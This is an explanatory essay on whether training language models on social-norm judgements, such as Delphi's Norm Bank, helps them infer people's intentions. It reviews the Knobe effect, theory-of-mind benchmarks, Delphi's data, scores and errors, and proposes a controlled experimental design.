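# Does training on social norms help language models understand human intentions?

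## How social norms could help a model work out what people intend

A social norm is a shared expectation about how to behave in a given situation, such as keeping your voice down in a library or not opening a stranger's letters. People use norms to decide what to do and to make sense of what others do. In recent years researchers have gathered large collections of everyday moral and social judgements and trained language models on them. A language model is a program that learns from a great deal of text to predict the next word, and can answer questions as a result. Delphi, trained on 1.7 million such judgements, is the best-known example of a model trained this way. One hope behind this work is that a model that can recognise what people find rude, kind or expected will be better at working out why they act as they do.

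*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) was an early paper to call norms crucial to understanding the causes and intents of people's actions in stories. In its opening example, someone wants to call the police on a neighbour. This looks merely hostile until the reader recalls that people are expected to report crimes, which suggests a possible motive. The team collected 292,000 short "rules of thumb" that crowd workers wrote about real situations. Several rules often apply to one act. For "punching a friend who stole from me", the rules are that injuring people is unacceptable, that people should not steal, that betraying a friend is bad, and that it is OK to want revenge. Only the rule about revenge suggests what the puncher might have wanted; the others are about who did wrong. The team tested whether models could produce fitting rules for new situations, but did not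 test whether those models understood intentions better.

### Four abilities under one name

In *Intelligence and Its Uses*, the psychologist Edward Thorndike (1920) gave the standard definition of social intelligence as the ability to understand and manage other people, "to act wisely in human relations". He separated it from skill with machines and skill with ideas, and remarked that the best mechanic in a factory may fail as a foreman. Researchers who test language models often fail to distinguish between at least four abilities that fall under this definition.

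One rule of thumb in *Social Chemistry 101* is that it is rude to run a blender at five in the morning. Suppose a woman in a block of flats does so. Her neighbour can judge that this is unacceptable, infer why she did it, and keep track of what she believes, for instance that the flat next door is empty this week. He can also respond well, by knocking on her door, leaving a note or letting it go. Inferring her reasons and tracking her beliefs are both part of what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to reason from them. Yang, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *Socially Aware Language Technologies*, distinguish theory of mind from a broader social awareness that also includes norms, culture and the relations between speakers.

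The distinctions matter because models can be strong in one of these abilities and weak in another. General models were already very good at judging acceptability in 2025. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) paired 37 behaviours with 15 places, had 555 Americans rate how appropriate the combinations were on a scale from 0 to 9, and asked models to estimate the average ratings. GPT-4.5 came closer to the average than any of the 555 people did. The comparison somewhat favours the model, because it was asked to estimate the average while the people gave their own ratings. More importantly, the task doesn't test whether a model understands intentions, since an item such as "laughing at a job interview" gives no reason for the laughter. One of the model's largest errors was on reading in church, which it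 rated 2.73 and people rated 6.43. Perhaps people pictured someone with a prayer book, and so supplied a motive that the model did not.

A model can also correctly identify what someone believes without using that information to predict or judge their actions. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses two-sentence stories to test this. In one, a can of crisps has mould inside, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The questions are whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and, given that she paid, whether that was reasonable. GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, answered 98.5% of the questions about awareness correctly, 64.4% of those about the next action and 40.0% of those about reasonableness, where guessing would give 50%. The last result bears directly on norm training, because a model can have learned that buying spoiled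 food is foolish, correctly infer that Mary is unaware of the mould, and still judge her unreasonable for paying.

A model can also understand someone's motives well and still reply less well than a person would. *SI-Bench* (Huang, Zhao and Gao, 2025) had annotators score models on real conversations from a Chinese social app. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 8.04 out of 10 for reading the other person's motivation, compared with 5.68 for a human expert, but its direct replies scored 5.94 to the expert's 6.40. The expert was a single graduate student, and the models wrote longer analyses, which the scoring favoured, so I would not rely on the size of either gap.

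### From a broken norm to a motive

Why should knowing that the blender is rude help anyone guess the woman's reasons? Because the norm changes how much her neighbour can learn from the noise. Some invented figures show the arithmetic. Say one resident in ten has a pressing reason to use a blender on a given day. In the afternoon nothing discourages the others, both groups blend equally often, and the sound leaves the neighbour's estimate where it was, at one in ten. At five in the morning most people hold back. If residents with a pressing reason go ahead half the time and the rest only one time in a hundred, the chance that this resident has such a reason becomes

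0.1 × 0.5 / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.85.

The neighbour can now be fairly confident that something outweighed the norm, but he still does not know what. She may not care about other people, which is the easy guess and often right, or she may have a pressing need. For example, her jaw may be wired shut, so that she has to have a liquid meal before an early shift. In that case, a neighbour who simply concludes that she is rude has judged the act as most people would but got the motive wrong. If she believes that nobody is next door, he has also misread her attitude to the norm, because as far as she knows she is disturbing no one. A model trained on judgements of conduct could make the same mistakes.

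### Knobe's chairman

The best-known evidence that people link norms and intentions comes from two small experiments in Knobe (2003), *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*. In the first, 78 people in a Manhattan park read one of two versions of a story about a company chairman. In one version, he hears that a new programme will raise profits and also harm the environment. He replies that he does not care at all about harming the environment and only wants the profit, and the programme goes ahead and does the damage. Of the people who read this version, 82% said he harmed the environment intentionally. The other version had "help" in place of "harm", and 77% of its readers said he did not help the environment intentionally. The second experiment found the same pattern among 42 people, using a story about a lieutenant who cares only about taking a hill and sends soldiers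 either into or out of the line of fire. In that experiment, 77% called the harm intentional and 70% called the help unintentional.

This pattern is now called the side-effect effect, or the Knobe effect, and it has held up very well. *Quantifying the Knobe effect* (Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder, 2026) tested the chairman story on a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany. In the harm version, 90.5% judged the side effect intentional, compared with 7.5% in the help version. The gap was about 20 percentage points smaller among first-generation immigrants than among natives, and about 11 points larger among managers than non-managers.

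The chairman professes the same indifference whether he harms or helps, and researchers still disagree about why people's answers about his intention differ. Knobe noticed that people blamed the agents for harm far more than they praised them for help, and suggested that this difference might explain the answers about intention. He later argued that moral evaluation is part of what people mean by "intentionally". Others hold that the wish to blame biases an otherwise neutral judgement.

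Uttich and Lombrozo (2010), in *Norms inform mental state ascriptions*, gave an explanation much closer to the blender arithmetic. A norm gives everyone a reason to comply, so an observer who sees compliance learns little about the person. Nobody assumes that a speaker who wears a black gown at a graduation ceremony loves gowns. Someone who wears the same gown in a café must have a reason strong enough to outweigh the reasons for dressing normally. Likewise, the chairman who accepts harm to the environment has shown that he ranks profit above it. When the programme helps the environment, both considerations favour going ahead, so his choice doesn't reveal which he ranks higher.

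If this is right, changing the norm should change people's answers even when the outcome stays fixed. In the first experiment, with 300 students, a programme carried a 25% risk of environmental harm, and the industry standard allowed either up to 45% or only up to 5%. Across the stories, participants found "intentionally" more fitting when the agent broke the standard. The same held for a convention about a product's colour, with no moral stakes. The differences were modest. In a rerun of the chairman story with 431 people, the average rating on a seven-point scale was 4.96 when he broke the standard and 4.42 when he kept it.

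The second experiment moved the story into the world of a supervillain, whose henchmen are supposed to do evil. When the characters were superheroes, the 96 participants rated harmful side effects as more intentional than helpful ones. For villains, that difference disappeared or, if anything, reversed, although participants still thought the harm was bad. An observer therefore needs to know the norms that apply to the agent, which may differ from the observer's own. This may be difficult for a model trained mostly on one population's judgements.

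A third experiment asked 156 students to predict what the agents would do next. Harmful side effects shifted predictions further from the baseline than helpful ones did. The difference was clear for the chairman but weak for a doctor in a parallel story. Uttich and Lombrozo inferred motives from these predictions without asking participants what the agents wanted. There is also contrary evidence from Papadopoulos (2024), who used psychiatric diagnoses to change the norms that participants applied to an agent and found that ratings of intention did not change accordingly.

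I find the informational argument persuasive however the debate over the side-effect effect is settled, because it assumes only that norms influence conduct. But it gives norm training less support than enthusiasts need. The participants in these studies could already reason about minds and used the norm as one more piece of evidence. Uttich and Lombrozo also cite work on children under four, who expect a person to follow a norm even if that person has never heard of it. In many such cases, older children and adults expect the person's preferences to win out. A model that learned only the norms might get no further than the younger children. And if a test is scored against the majority's answer, a model can answer correctly about the chairman by learning that people call bad side effects intentional, without working out what the chairman wanted.

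### What a test score can establish

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a broad mass of text. Fine-tuning trains that model further on examples of a particular task, changing its internal numbers, called weights. Norm training here means extra training on many judgements of conduct before the task of interest. Zero-shot use means asking a question with no solved examples in the prompt, while few-shot use means including a handful without changing the weights. Many tests are multiple-choice, and accuracy is the share of questions on which the model picks the right option. The chance level is the accuracy expected from blind guessing, which is 50% with two options and 33% with three. A score well below chance, like GPT-5's 40.0% on Mary's purchase and similar questions, suggests a systematic error.

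A few-shot prompt can sometimes work better than updating a model's weights. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) gave models the same solved questions either in the prompt or through a brief weight update. On one set of stories, Llama-3.1-8B scored 56.4% with the prompt and 43.1% with the update, while GPT-oss-20B scored 28.9% with the prompt and 36.0% with the update. So a gain after training does not by itself show that the training was necessary.

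A high score on a test of social intelligence doesn't necessarily show that a model has it. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, illustrate this with the mirror test, in which an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead shows self-recognition by touching the dot. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects red, and the robot would pass without recognising itself. They add that researchers mean different things by "having" theory of mind. Some mean that a model gives the answers people give, and others mean that it reaches them by the same kind of computation.

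Construct validity is psychologists' term for how well a test score reflects the ability it stands for. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 tests of language models and found that 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity and only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Most AI researchers still report scores as if they were abilities, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). Average scores add to the problem because they can hide large differences between abilities. Saxena and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B scored 51.5% overall on the *SimpleToM* stories, but 99.4% on questions about what characters know and 28.9% on questions about what they will do.

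Psychologists have struggled to measure social intelligence in humans too. Thorndike warned that it "eludes the formal standardized conditions of the testing laboratory", because it needs real people to respond to and time to adapt. Much of the field used standardized tests anyway. Landy's *History, Her Story* describes the research from 1920 to the early 1960s as largely a mindless search for anything that correlated with one popular, ill-conceived test from 1926.

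A sound answer on norm training therefore takes several steps:

1. Say which ability is in question, and measure its parts separately, as Bean and colleagues recommend. "Infers why people act" is a different claim from "knows what is rude".
2. Train a model on norms and keep an otherwise identical copy without that training.
3. Check whether the norm-trained model's judgements change when only the intention changes, as when someone breaks a window to rescue a child or to steal.
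4. Choose a test that asks for motives, beliefs or likely actions, and whose answers do not follow from acceptability alone.
5. Look for shortcuts in the test, such as correct options that a model can spot without reading the story.
6. Give both copies the same further training and compare them, with an estimate of uncertainty. The difference is what the norms added.
7. Put the same questions to general large models, zero-shot and few-shot. If they do better with no special training, norm training may still have worked and yet not be worth the trouble.
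8. Test the models in conversation, where they have to do something with what they have understood.

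## Building a norm-trained model

Delphi's builders set out to describe how people judge everyday conduct, without deciding what is actually right. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, followed a 1951 proposal by the philosopher John Rawls that a theorist could put many situations to many people, look for patterns in their judgements and extend those patterns to new cases. Rawls never tried it, but the Delphi team, most of them at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, did so with crowd workers and a language model. They preferred examples to principles partly because principles can conflict. "It's wrong to lie" and "it's wrong to hurt your loved ones" conflict when the truth would hurt a loved one, and the team doubted that a program could weigh one against the other.

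Norm training consists entirely of such examples, so any help with intentions would have to come from them.

### What went into Norm Bank

The team built Norm Bank entirely from existing collections of judgements, which they rewrote in a common question-and-answer format. Four of these collections matter here. A fifth, Scruples, adds 28,296 pairs of situations to compare, but the team did not intend people to use Delphi for such comparisons.

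*Social Chemistry 101* supplies 1.45 million of the 1.67 million items. Forbes and colleagues took 104,000 one-sentence situations from two Reddit forums (one for confessions, one where people ask whether they were in the wrong), the American advice column Dear Abby, and a set of simple five-sentence stories. In one Reddit title, someone wants to uninvite a friend, or former friend, from their wedding for criticizing the marriage. Workers wrote one to five rules for each situation, as if teaching a five-year-old how to behave. Two of the rules for the wedding situation are that it is reasonable to withdraw an invitation from someone who is no longer a friend, and that it is tacky to tell an invited guest not to come.

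A worker then split each rule into an action and a verdict, and placed the verdict on a five-step scale from very bad to very good. Workers were told to transcribe the rule's own verdict, and could show disagreement only in a separate estimate of how many people would share it. Jiang and colleagues reduced the verdict to three classes and left out the estimate, so Delphi's training doesn't distinguish contested rules from universal ones.

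ETHICS, a set of moral tests that Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021, supplies about 21,000 items. They come from scenarios of one or two sentences that crowd workers wrote for its commonsense part. A typical entry is "I used the food with permission", labeled "good". Hendrycks and colleagues chose scenarios that few people would dispute and left out subjects such as capital punishment. The ETHICS labels give only right or wrong, so the Delphi team picked the wording of each answer from a hand-made list of phrases.

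*Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2020) is the only source built around a person's goal. Each worker saw three norms from *Social Chemistry 101* and wrote a seven-sentence story about one of them. In one story, the norm is that people should keep their pets on a leash. James takes his energetic border collie on long walks, intending to tire her out so that she will be calm at home. The story then splits into two versions. In the moral version, he keeps her on the leash for a full hour, and she flops down exhausted when they get back. In the immoral version, he lets her off to run around, and she jumps on a pedestrian, who threatens to call animal control. The team collected about 14,000 stories and kept 12,000 after checking them. These became 144,000 items in Norm Bank.

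Social Bias Frames supplies about 28,000 items from online posts, which workers marked for offensiveness, sexual content and implied stereotypes, among other things. Jiang and colleagues turned each post into an act of speech for Delphi to judge, such as "saying we shouldn't lower our standards to hire women". This counts as bad because it implies that hiring women means hiring worse candidates. They included these posts to counter racism and sexism that Delphi might pick up elsewhere.

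The total of 1.7 million overstates how much people judged. Most items are free-form, which means that they describe an act and ask for a verdict. A free-form act from *Social Chemistry 101* appears four times: alone, as a question, with its situation, and as a question with its situation. An act from *Moral Stories* appears six times, because there are also two versions that add the intention. The remaining *Social Chemistry 101* items are yes/no items, which present a rule to accept or reject, once as written and once with its verdict reversed. Dividing the number of items by the number of forms gives a whole number each time:

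| Source and type of item | Separate acts or rules | Forms of each | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Social Chemistry 101*, free-form | 242,905 | 4 | 971,620 |
| *Social Chemistry 101*, yes/no | 238,757 | 2 | 477,514 |
| *Moral Stories* | 24,000 | 6 | 144,000 |
| Social Bias Frames | 14,121 | 2 | 28,242 |
| ETHICS | 10,474 | 2 | 20,948 |

The yes/no rules come from the same collection as the free-form acts, so Norm Bank is built from roughly 290,000 separate acts.

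### Where the data mention intentions

Every entry in *Moral Stories* states an intention, but only a third of its items in Norm Bank include it. Those 48,000 items make up about 3% of Norm Bank, and even they do little to train a model to use the intention. James wants to tire out his dog in both versions of the story, so his intention alone cannot distinguish the bad version from the good one. The same is true of every story, because Emelin and colleagues told workers that both acts had to achieve the same goal.

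Their own experiments don't show how much the intention helps. They trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to tell moral acts from immoral ones, and split the data in three ways to make the test harder. Given only the act, the model was right 79% to 84% of the time. Adding the norm raised this to between 87% and 92%, and adding the situation and intention too raised it to between 90% and 93%. The situation and intention were always added together, so either could explain the last gain.

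A second experiment suggests that serving a goal and following a norm are separate skills. Emelin and colleagues asked BART, another model of the time, to describe an act that achieved the stated intention and either kept or broke the norm, as instructed. Human raters judged that its acts achieved the intention in 81% of cases but kept or broke the norm as instructed in only 66%.

Workers for Social Bias Frames also marked whether a post was meant to offend, but Jiang and colleagues did not use this label. In Norm Bank a post is bad if it is offensive or lewd, whatever its author meant. Emelin and colleagues point out that *Social Chemistry 101* and ETHICS do not consider people's motivations. Some situations happen to mention a motive, such as a confession in which someone pretends to hate pickles so that their partner can have them, but nobody labelled the motive or asked a model to find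 it.

ATOMIC, a dataset that Sap and colleagues published in 2019, is a more natural source of data about motives than Norm Bank, which does not include it. Its entries link an everyday event to what people would normally infer from it, including why the person did it, what they needed beforehand and how others would see them. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, the 2025 journal version of the Delphi research by Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, describes a later hybrid system that includes COMET, a model descended from ATOMIC and trained on 1.33 million entries of this kind. Given the event "shooting a bear to save your child", COMET generates the inferences that the person wanted to protect themselves, needed a gun and will seem brave.

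The hybrid system checks such suggestions against ten moral rules, including "do not kill". It also collects Delphi's verdicts on the event, on its parts and on several paraphrases, drops verdicts that contradict the others, and takes a majority vote among the rest. The hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi alone on difficult questions from Delphi's users, but 2.0% less accurate on Norm Bank.

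This system uses a guess about the motive to help judge the act. Understanding people requires the opposite step, inferring the motive from the act and the norm, as when the neighbour hears a blender at five in the morning and tries to work out why someone is using it. No item in Norm Bank tests that inference.

### From T5 to Delphi

Delphi started as T5-11B, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, or weights, that takes in text and produces text. A group that included three of the researchers who later built Delphi had already trained T5-11B on six sets of commonsense questions, such as which way of doing a household task would work and what is likely to happen next in a story. They called the result UNICORN. Jiang and colleagues built Delphi on UNICORN because moral judgements often depend on unstated facts. For example, judging whether it is all right to ask a child to touch a socket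 with a coin requires knowing about live wires.

Starting from UNICORN makes it harder to tell whether training on norms helps a model understand intentions. Social IQa, one of the six datasets used to train UNICORN, includes questions about why people do things. A model built on UNICORN has therefore been trained on questions about motives before it sees Norm Bank, so a good score on such questions may not come from the norm training at all.

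In the last stage, the team fine-tuned the model on Norm Bank. They adjusted the weights 400,000 times, using 16 items each time, to make the recorded answers more likely. Four passes through the data took about 72 hours on Google's specialised chips. The team also varied the grammar, punctuation and capital letters to keep the model from depending on exact wording.

Delphi answers with a class and a short text. For a yes/no item, the class is agreement or disagreement. Given the statement "women cannot be scientists", Delphi should disagree and add "no, women can". The team produced many of the false statements automatically. For example, they took the rule that it's okay to turn down trips you don't want to attend, changed "okay" to "wrong", and recorded "no, it's ok" as the correct answer.

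The answer to a free-form item has a class, which is positive, discretionary (a matter of personal choice) or negative, and a more specific text label. For example, driving a friend to the airport is "good", doing it without bringing your licence is "irresponsible", and doing it in a stolen car is "bad". These answers are often sensible, but they are about the act and don't explain why the driver left the licence at home.

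### What the 92.8% measures

Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi judged 92.8% of items correctly when tested on items it had not seen in training. They sampled 1,000 free-form and 1,000 yes/no items and asked three crowd workers whether each of Delphi's written answers was plausible. By majority vote, the workers accepted 91.2% of the free-form answers and 94.3% of the yes/no answers, which average to 92.8%.

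An answer can be plausible without matching the original label. Delphi's free-form classes matched the labels 80.4% of the time. Most of the errors confuse positive with discretionary, which is often a fine distinction. Eating apples, for example, is good for you but not especially moral. Counting those two classes as one raises the match rate to 93.5%.

The team also trained versions without the UNICORN stage and with T5-large, a much smaller model of about 770 million parameters. The table gives the percentage of labels that each version matched. The last row shows the result of always choosing the most common class.

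| Version | Free-form, three classes | Free-form, two classes | Yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 80.4 | 93.5 | 98.0 |
| T5-11B without UNICORN | 80.4 | 93.3 | 98.0 |
| T5-large without UNICORN | 80.0 | 91.5 | 97.4 |
| Most common class | 40.6 | 66.1 | 50.0 |

The commonsense stage made almost no difference to these scores. Model size made slightly more difference, but a model about fourteen times as large scored less than two points higher with two classes. The yes/no items were easy for every version, perhaps partly because a statement with a reversed verdict, such as "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", often sounds wrong immediately.

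Jiang and colleagues trained T5-large on shares of Norm Bank from 0.1% to 100%. With the smallest share, about 1,400 items, the model reached 86.9% accuracy. With the full data it reached 93.2%, according to the journal version of their paper. The 1,400 items therefore gave about three-quarters of the full data's improvement over always choosing the more common of two classes. T5 had probably learned a good deal about approval and disapproval in pretraining, mostly learned from the first items how to express this in the required form, and gained only refinements from the rest.

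The kind of example mattered too. The team picked out simple situations, such as "speaking", by excluding every item that contained a word from a long list of prepositions, conjunctions and similar words, which left about 7% of the training data. They trained one model on these items and another on a random 1% of the data, which also included compound situations, such as "speaking loudly in a library". The second model scored 89.7%, compared with 87.1% for the first, with about a seventh as much data.

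This comparison is somewhat relevant to intentions because the simple items exclude words such as "to", "for", "so" and "because", which often introduce a person's purpose or reason. The simple items therefore contain hardly any purposes, but they also lack places, times and companions, so the result doesn't show which of these the model needed. The mixture also had the advantage of resembling the test, whose items were mostly compound.

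To test whether Delphi could handle new combinations, the team wrote 259 situations by adding details to simple acts. Delphi was right on 88.7% of them. For example, it rated mowing the lawn late at night as unacceptable, but as acceptable "if you live in the middle of nowhere". This is good evidence that Delphi had learned more than a list of approved acts.

### Whose judgements Delphi predicts

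All these scores measure Delphi's agreement with annotators like those who supplied its training data. A high score shows that Delphi can predict what such people would say about an act, but not that they are right or that other people would agree with them.

Only 137 workers took part in the tasks for *Social Chemistry 101*, the source of 87% of Norm Bank. If all of them wrote rules, each wrote more than 2,000 on average. Of these workers, 89% were white and 7% Black, 55% were women, 44% had a bachelor's degree, and 94% had spent at least ten years in the United States. The workers who wrote the stories for *Moral Stories* were 77% white, and 98.5% lived in the United States. The annotators of Social Bias Frames were 82% white. Jiang and colleagues found no such information for ETHICS and collected none about the workers who rated Delphi's answers.

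Forbes and colleagues checked whether judgements varied with background by having 50 workers label each of 400 rules. Women, city dwellers, better-educated workers and those in Democratic-leaning states expected somewhat more people to agree with a verdict. The only clear difference in the verdict labels was a very small one by education. But the workers were transcribing verdicts that someone else had written, so their labels could match even if they disagreed about the act.

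Delphi's mistakes about other cultures are consistent with this. It correctly predicts that greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek is normal in France and rude in Vietnam. But it calls eating with the left hand normal in India or Sri Lanka, where many people find it unclean and offensive.

### Transfer to other moral tasks

Jiang and colleagues tested whether what Delphi learned from Norm Bank helps with other tasks. They gave Delphi, UNICORN and T5-11B the same 100 examples of a new task and compared the results. Delphi was made by training UNICORN on Norm Bank, so any difference between those two models' results comes from norm training.

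Two of the tasks were about hate speech. In DynaHate, people wrote or edited posts over four rounds, and the later rounds were designed to be harder. Latent Hatred consists of posts from hate groups and their followers, and many of the posts are hateful only by implication. The other tasks were the five parts of ETHICS: justice, duty, virtue, utilitarianism and commonsense morality. The DynaHate row below gives F1, a score that balances missed hate speech against false alarms, and the other rows give accuracy.

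| Task | Delphi | UNICORN | T5-11B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaHate, three later rounds | 67.6 | 62.3 | 56.1 |
| Latent Hatred | 71.0 | 66.5 | 67.1 |
| ETHICS: justice | 55.6 | 47.6 | 33.9 |
| ETHICS: duty | 49.6 | 24.7 | 16.9 |
| ETHICS: virtue | 29.5 | 20.1 | 1.6 |
| ETHICS: utilitarianism | 84.9 | 80.3 | 82.8 |
| ETHICS: commonsense | 81.0 | 72.8 | 69.9 |

Some of these scores look low because, for justice, duty and virtue, a model gets credit only if it answers every item in a group of four or five similar ones correctly. Delphi did best on every task in the table, and its score on duty was double UNICORN's.

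Some of these gains may not come from general knowledge of norms. Norm Bank contains thousands of offensive posts from Social Bias Frames, and training on those could explain the gains on hate speech. The team did not train a version without them. All 100 of the DynaHate training examples in this comparison came from the first round. On other posts from that round, Delphi scored 86.3, slightly below UNICORN's 86.9, so norm training helped only when the posts differed from the training examples. Delphi's lead shrank to about one point when the team tested models trained on DynaHate on a different dataset, Latent Hatred. Norm Bank also includes the short scenarios from the commonsense part of ETHICS, so that part is not entirely new to Delphi.

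I accept these results as evidence that norm training helps with other moral judgements when there are few examples to learn from. They are not evidence about intentions, because none of the tasks requires inferring an unstated motive. The closest is the virtue part of ETHICS, which covers character traits such as truthfulness, but knowing that someone is truthful is different from knowing what they want from a particular conversation.

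### Choices for a builder

The code and models are public, and researchers can request Norm Bank through a form. Anyone who wants to use them to study intentions should still consider changing how the models are trained.

Training on Norm Bank alone would test whether judgements of conduct help a model to understand motives. Adding ATOMIC might produce a better model, but then nobody could tell whether the norms or the recorded motives had helped. Training one copy on norms, one on ATOMIC and one on both would be more informative. Plain T5 is a safer starting point than UNICORN, whose earlier training would also make it harder to tell what the norms contributed, and Delphi's scores suggest that using T5 would only slightly reduce performance on the norms themselves. A builder could also reverse the task in *Moral Stories* by giving the model the norm, the situation and the act and asking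 for the intention. This would give the model practice at inferring intentions, which Norm Bank does not provide.

The choice of model size depends partly on budget. T5-large came close to Delphi on Norm Bank, and a builder can afford to train a small model several times to see how much the results vary by chance. T5-small-Delphi is much smaller still, with 60 million parameters, and was trained on three of the four main sources. But predicting a verdict may need less general knowledge than working out a motive, so a failure in a very small model would be weak evidence about larger ones.

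The choice of annotators can be harder to correct later. Jiang and colleagues tried to repair some of Delphi's biases. They first tested it on about 8,000 statements that a particular group has a particular human right, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of them overall, and 6.1% of those about groups defined by wealth or social status. The team then took 78,131 questions the public had asked Delphi, many of them about race, gender or other identities, and had at least three workers check each answer. Delphi+, a new model trained with these corrections, rejected 0.7% of the statements and did about as well as Delphi on Norm Bank.

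Such corrections work only for problems that someone has noticed, and more answers from similar workers will not supply another society's customs. These gaps also make intentions harder to infer. A model that thinks eating with the left hand is normal in India will misjudge the act and miss what might explain it, such as an injured right hand or the diner's recent arrival in the country.

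## Checking whether Delphi responds to intentions

No item in Norm Bank asks for a motive, but Delphi could still have learned from it that the purpose of an act matters. A simple check is to keep the act the same, change the purpose and see whether the verdict changes too. Researchers call two inputs that differ in one such detail a minimal pair. Jiang and colleagues published many of them, including these:

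| Act | Stated purpose | Delphi's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Killing a bear | none | wrong |
| Killing a bear | to save a child | okay |
| Killing a bear | to please a child | wrong |
| Skipping work | none | wrong |
| Skipping work | to visit the hospital | okay |
| Skipping work | to visit a museum | irresponsible |

The verdict on killing to please a child is the most informative. Pleasing a child is normally good, so a model that only checked whether the purpose sounded nice would have excused the killing. Delphi didn't, which suggests that it weighs the purpose against the act to some extent.

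Some of the team's situations add a further purpose behind the first. In one situation, a parent lets a baby cry in the crib to teach it to sleep. In another, the parent does this to teach the baby to sleep so that the parent can watch TV. A model that responded only to the first, respectable purpose would treat the two situations alike.

However, all of these inputs state the purpose, so Delphi only has to weigh the intention, not infer it.

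A stated purpose also implies other facts. "Killing a bear to save a child" implies that a child was in danger, and the danger alone might change the verdict. A better comparison would keep the danger in both versions. Suppose a hunter shoots a bear that is charging at a child. In one version he wants to save the child, and in the other he hasn't noticed the child and wants the bear's skin. The child survives either way, so only the hunter's intention could justify judging him differently.

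### The 259 hand-made situations

Delphi scored 88.7% on 259 situations hand-made by Jiang and colleagues. They report that it beat GPT-3, a general model from 2020, by 16.1 percentage points, but this compares Delphi with a run in which GPT-3 saw 30 solved examples and scored 72.6%. GPT-3 scored 75.4% with only three examples, so the fairer gap is 13.3 points, or about 34 situations. GPT-3 tended to keep its first verdict as the situations grew more complicated. For example, unlike Delphi, it disapproved of mowing the lawn at night even for someone who lives in the middle of nowhere.

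The team also checked how Delphi's verdict changed when they added a detail to a simple act. It always changed in the same direction as people's verdicts, but agreement fell to 74.5% when the size of the change also had to match. A model can move in the right direction but too far, for example by calling an act good when people find it only acceptable.

Perfect agreement on direction is impressive, but it depends on which situations the team chose to write. The same researchers list several cases, described below, in which an added detail moves Delphi's verdict the wrong way. The 259 situations vary times, places, tools and companions as well as purposes, and the scores combine them all. Much of Delphi's success could come from details such as a stolen lawnmower, which it can judge without considering what anyone wants.

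### When a good purpose excuses too much

Delphi labels genocide wrong, but labels "performing genocide if it creates jobs" acceptable. Creating jobs usually accompanies acts that people approve of, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that such harmless-sounding additions can reverse the verdict on a terrible act. GPT-3 made a similar mistake when it labeled exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child "good".

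Other errors involve details that should make no difference. Delphi condemns killing a cute bear but not an ugly one. It labels torturing a cat "cruel" if done in secret but "okay" if others don't see it. It labels practising the drums okay at noon and at 12:15 but rude at 12:30. These errors make the successful pairs harder to interpret. If "ugly" can change the verdict on killing a bear, "to save a child" may sometimes change it for equally poor reasons, even though the answer is right.

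Jiang and colleagues built their hybrid system to repair such errors. They show how it handles "mass genocide for greater good", which Delphi alone rates as neutral:

1. The system splits the event into its parts, "mass genocide" and "achieve a greater good". GPT-3 also writes paraphrases, and a filter removes those that change the meaning.
2. Delphi judges the parts and the paraphrases. It rates genocide as negative and achieving a greater good as positive. It rates the paraphrases, such as "mass genocide in the name of the greater good", as negative.
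3. COMET, the model trained on everyday motives and reactions, adds likely inferences about the event. A program counts the morally loaded terms in them and applies rules based on ten principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert. The rule against killing gives a negative verdict.
4. The system links every pair of verdicts that logically conflict.
5. It then chooses which verdicts to keep, takes a majority vote among them and returns the result, which here is negative.

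The choice in the last step is a small optimisation problem. Each of Delphi's verdicts on the whole event or a paraphrase has a weight of 3, and each verdict on a part or from a rule has a weight of 1. The system maximises

total weight of the verdicts kept + number of conflicts removed,

where dropping either verdict in a conflicting pair removes the conflict. Dropping a verdict with a weight of 3 therefore pays off only if it conflicts with at least four verdicts that remain. A single odd answer from Delphi can lose to a large enough group of sensible ones.

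This works for genocide because almost every other way of putting the question gives the right answer. But the system judges "achieve a greater good" as a separate act, without checking whether that purpose could justify genocide. The closest it comes is a rule that killing is probably neutral if the inferences point more strongly to protecting life than to killing. Those inferences can also get the purpose wrong. For example, COMET infers that someone who shoots a bear to save a child is protecting themselves. The hybrid's 3.7% gain on difficult questions from users therefore shows that outvoting Delphi's odd answers helps, but it is weak evidence that the hybrid understands purposes any better.

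### Conventions, customs and whose verdict it is

An observer looks for a hidden motive only when something about an act needs explaining. Delphi's verdicts are often a poor guide to which acts do. Besides its mistake about eating with the left hand in India, it wrongly accepts greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek in Qatar.

Delphi also makes the opposite error, labelling acts wrong when they are merely odd. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, gave it 16 short descriptions of people breaking a convention, such as a man who puts ketchup all over his chicken Caesar salad. In an earlier study, 330 people had rated descriptions of this kind 0.2 on average on a scale of wrongness from 0 to 4. Delphi labelled 11 of the 16 wrong. It did the same for all five stories about disgusting but harmless acts, including one in which a family eats its dog after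 a car has killed it. An observer who relied on these labels might suspect that the man put ketchup on his salad to offend someone, when he probably did it for the taste.

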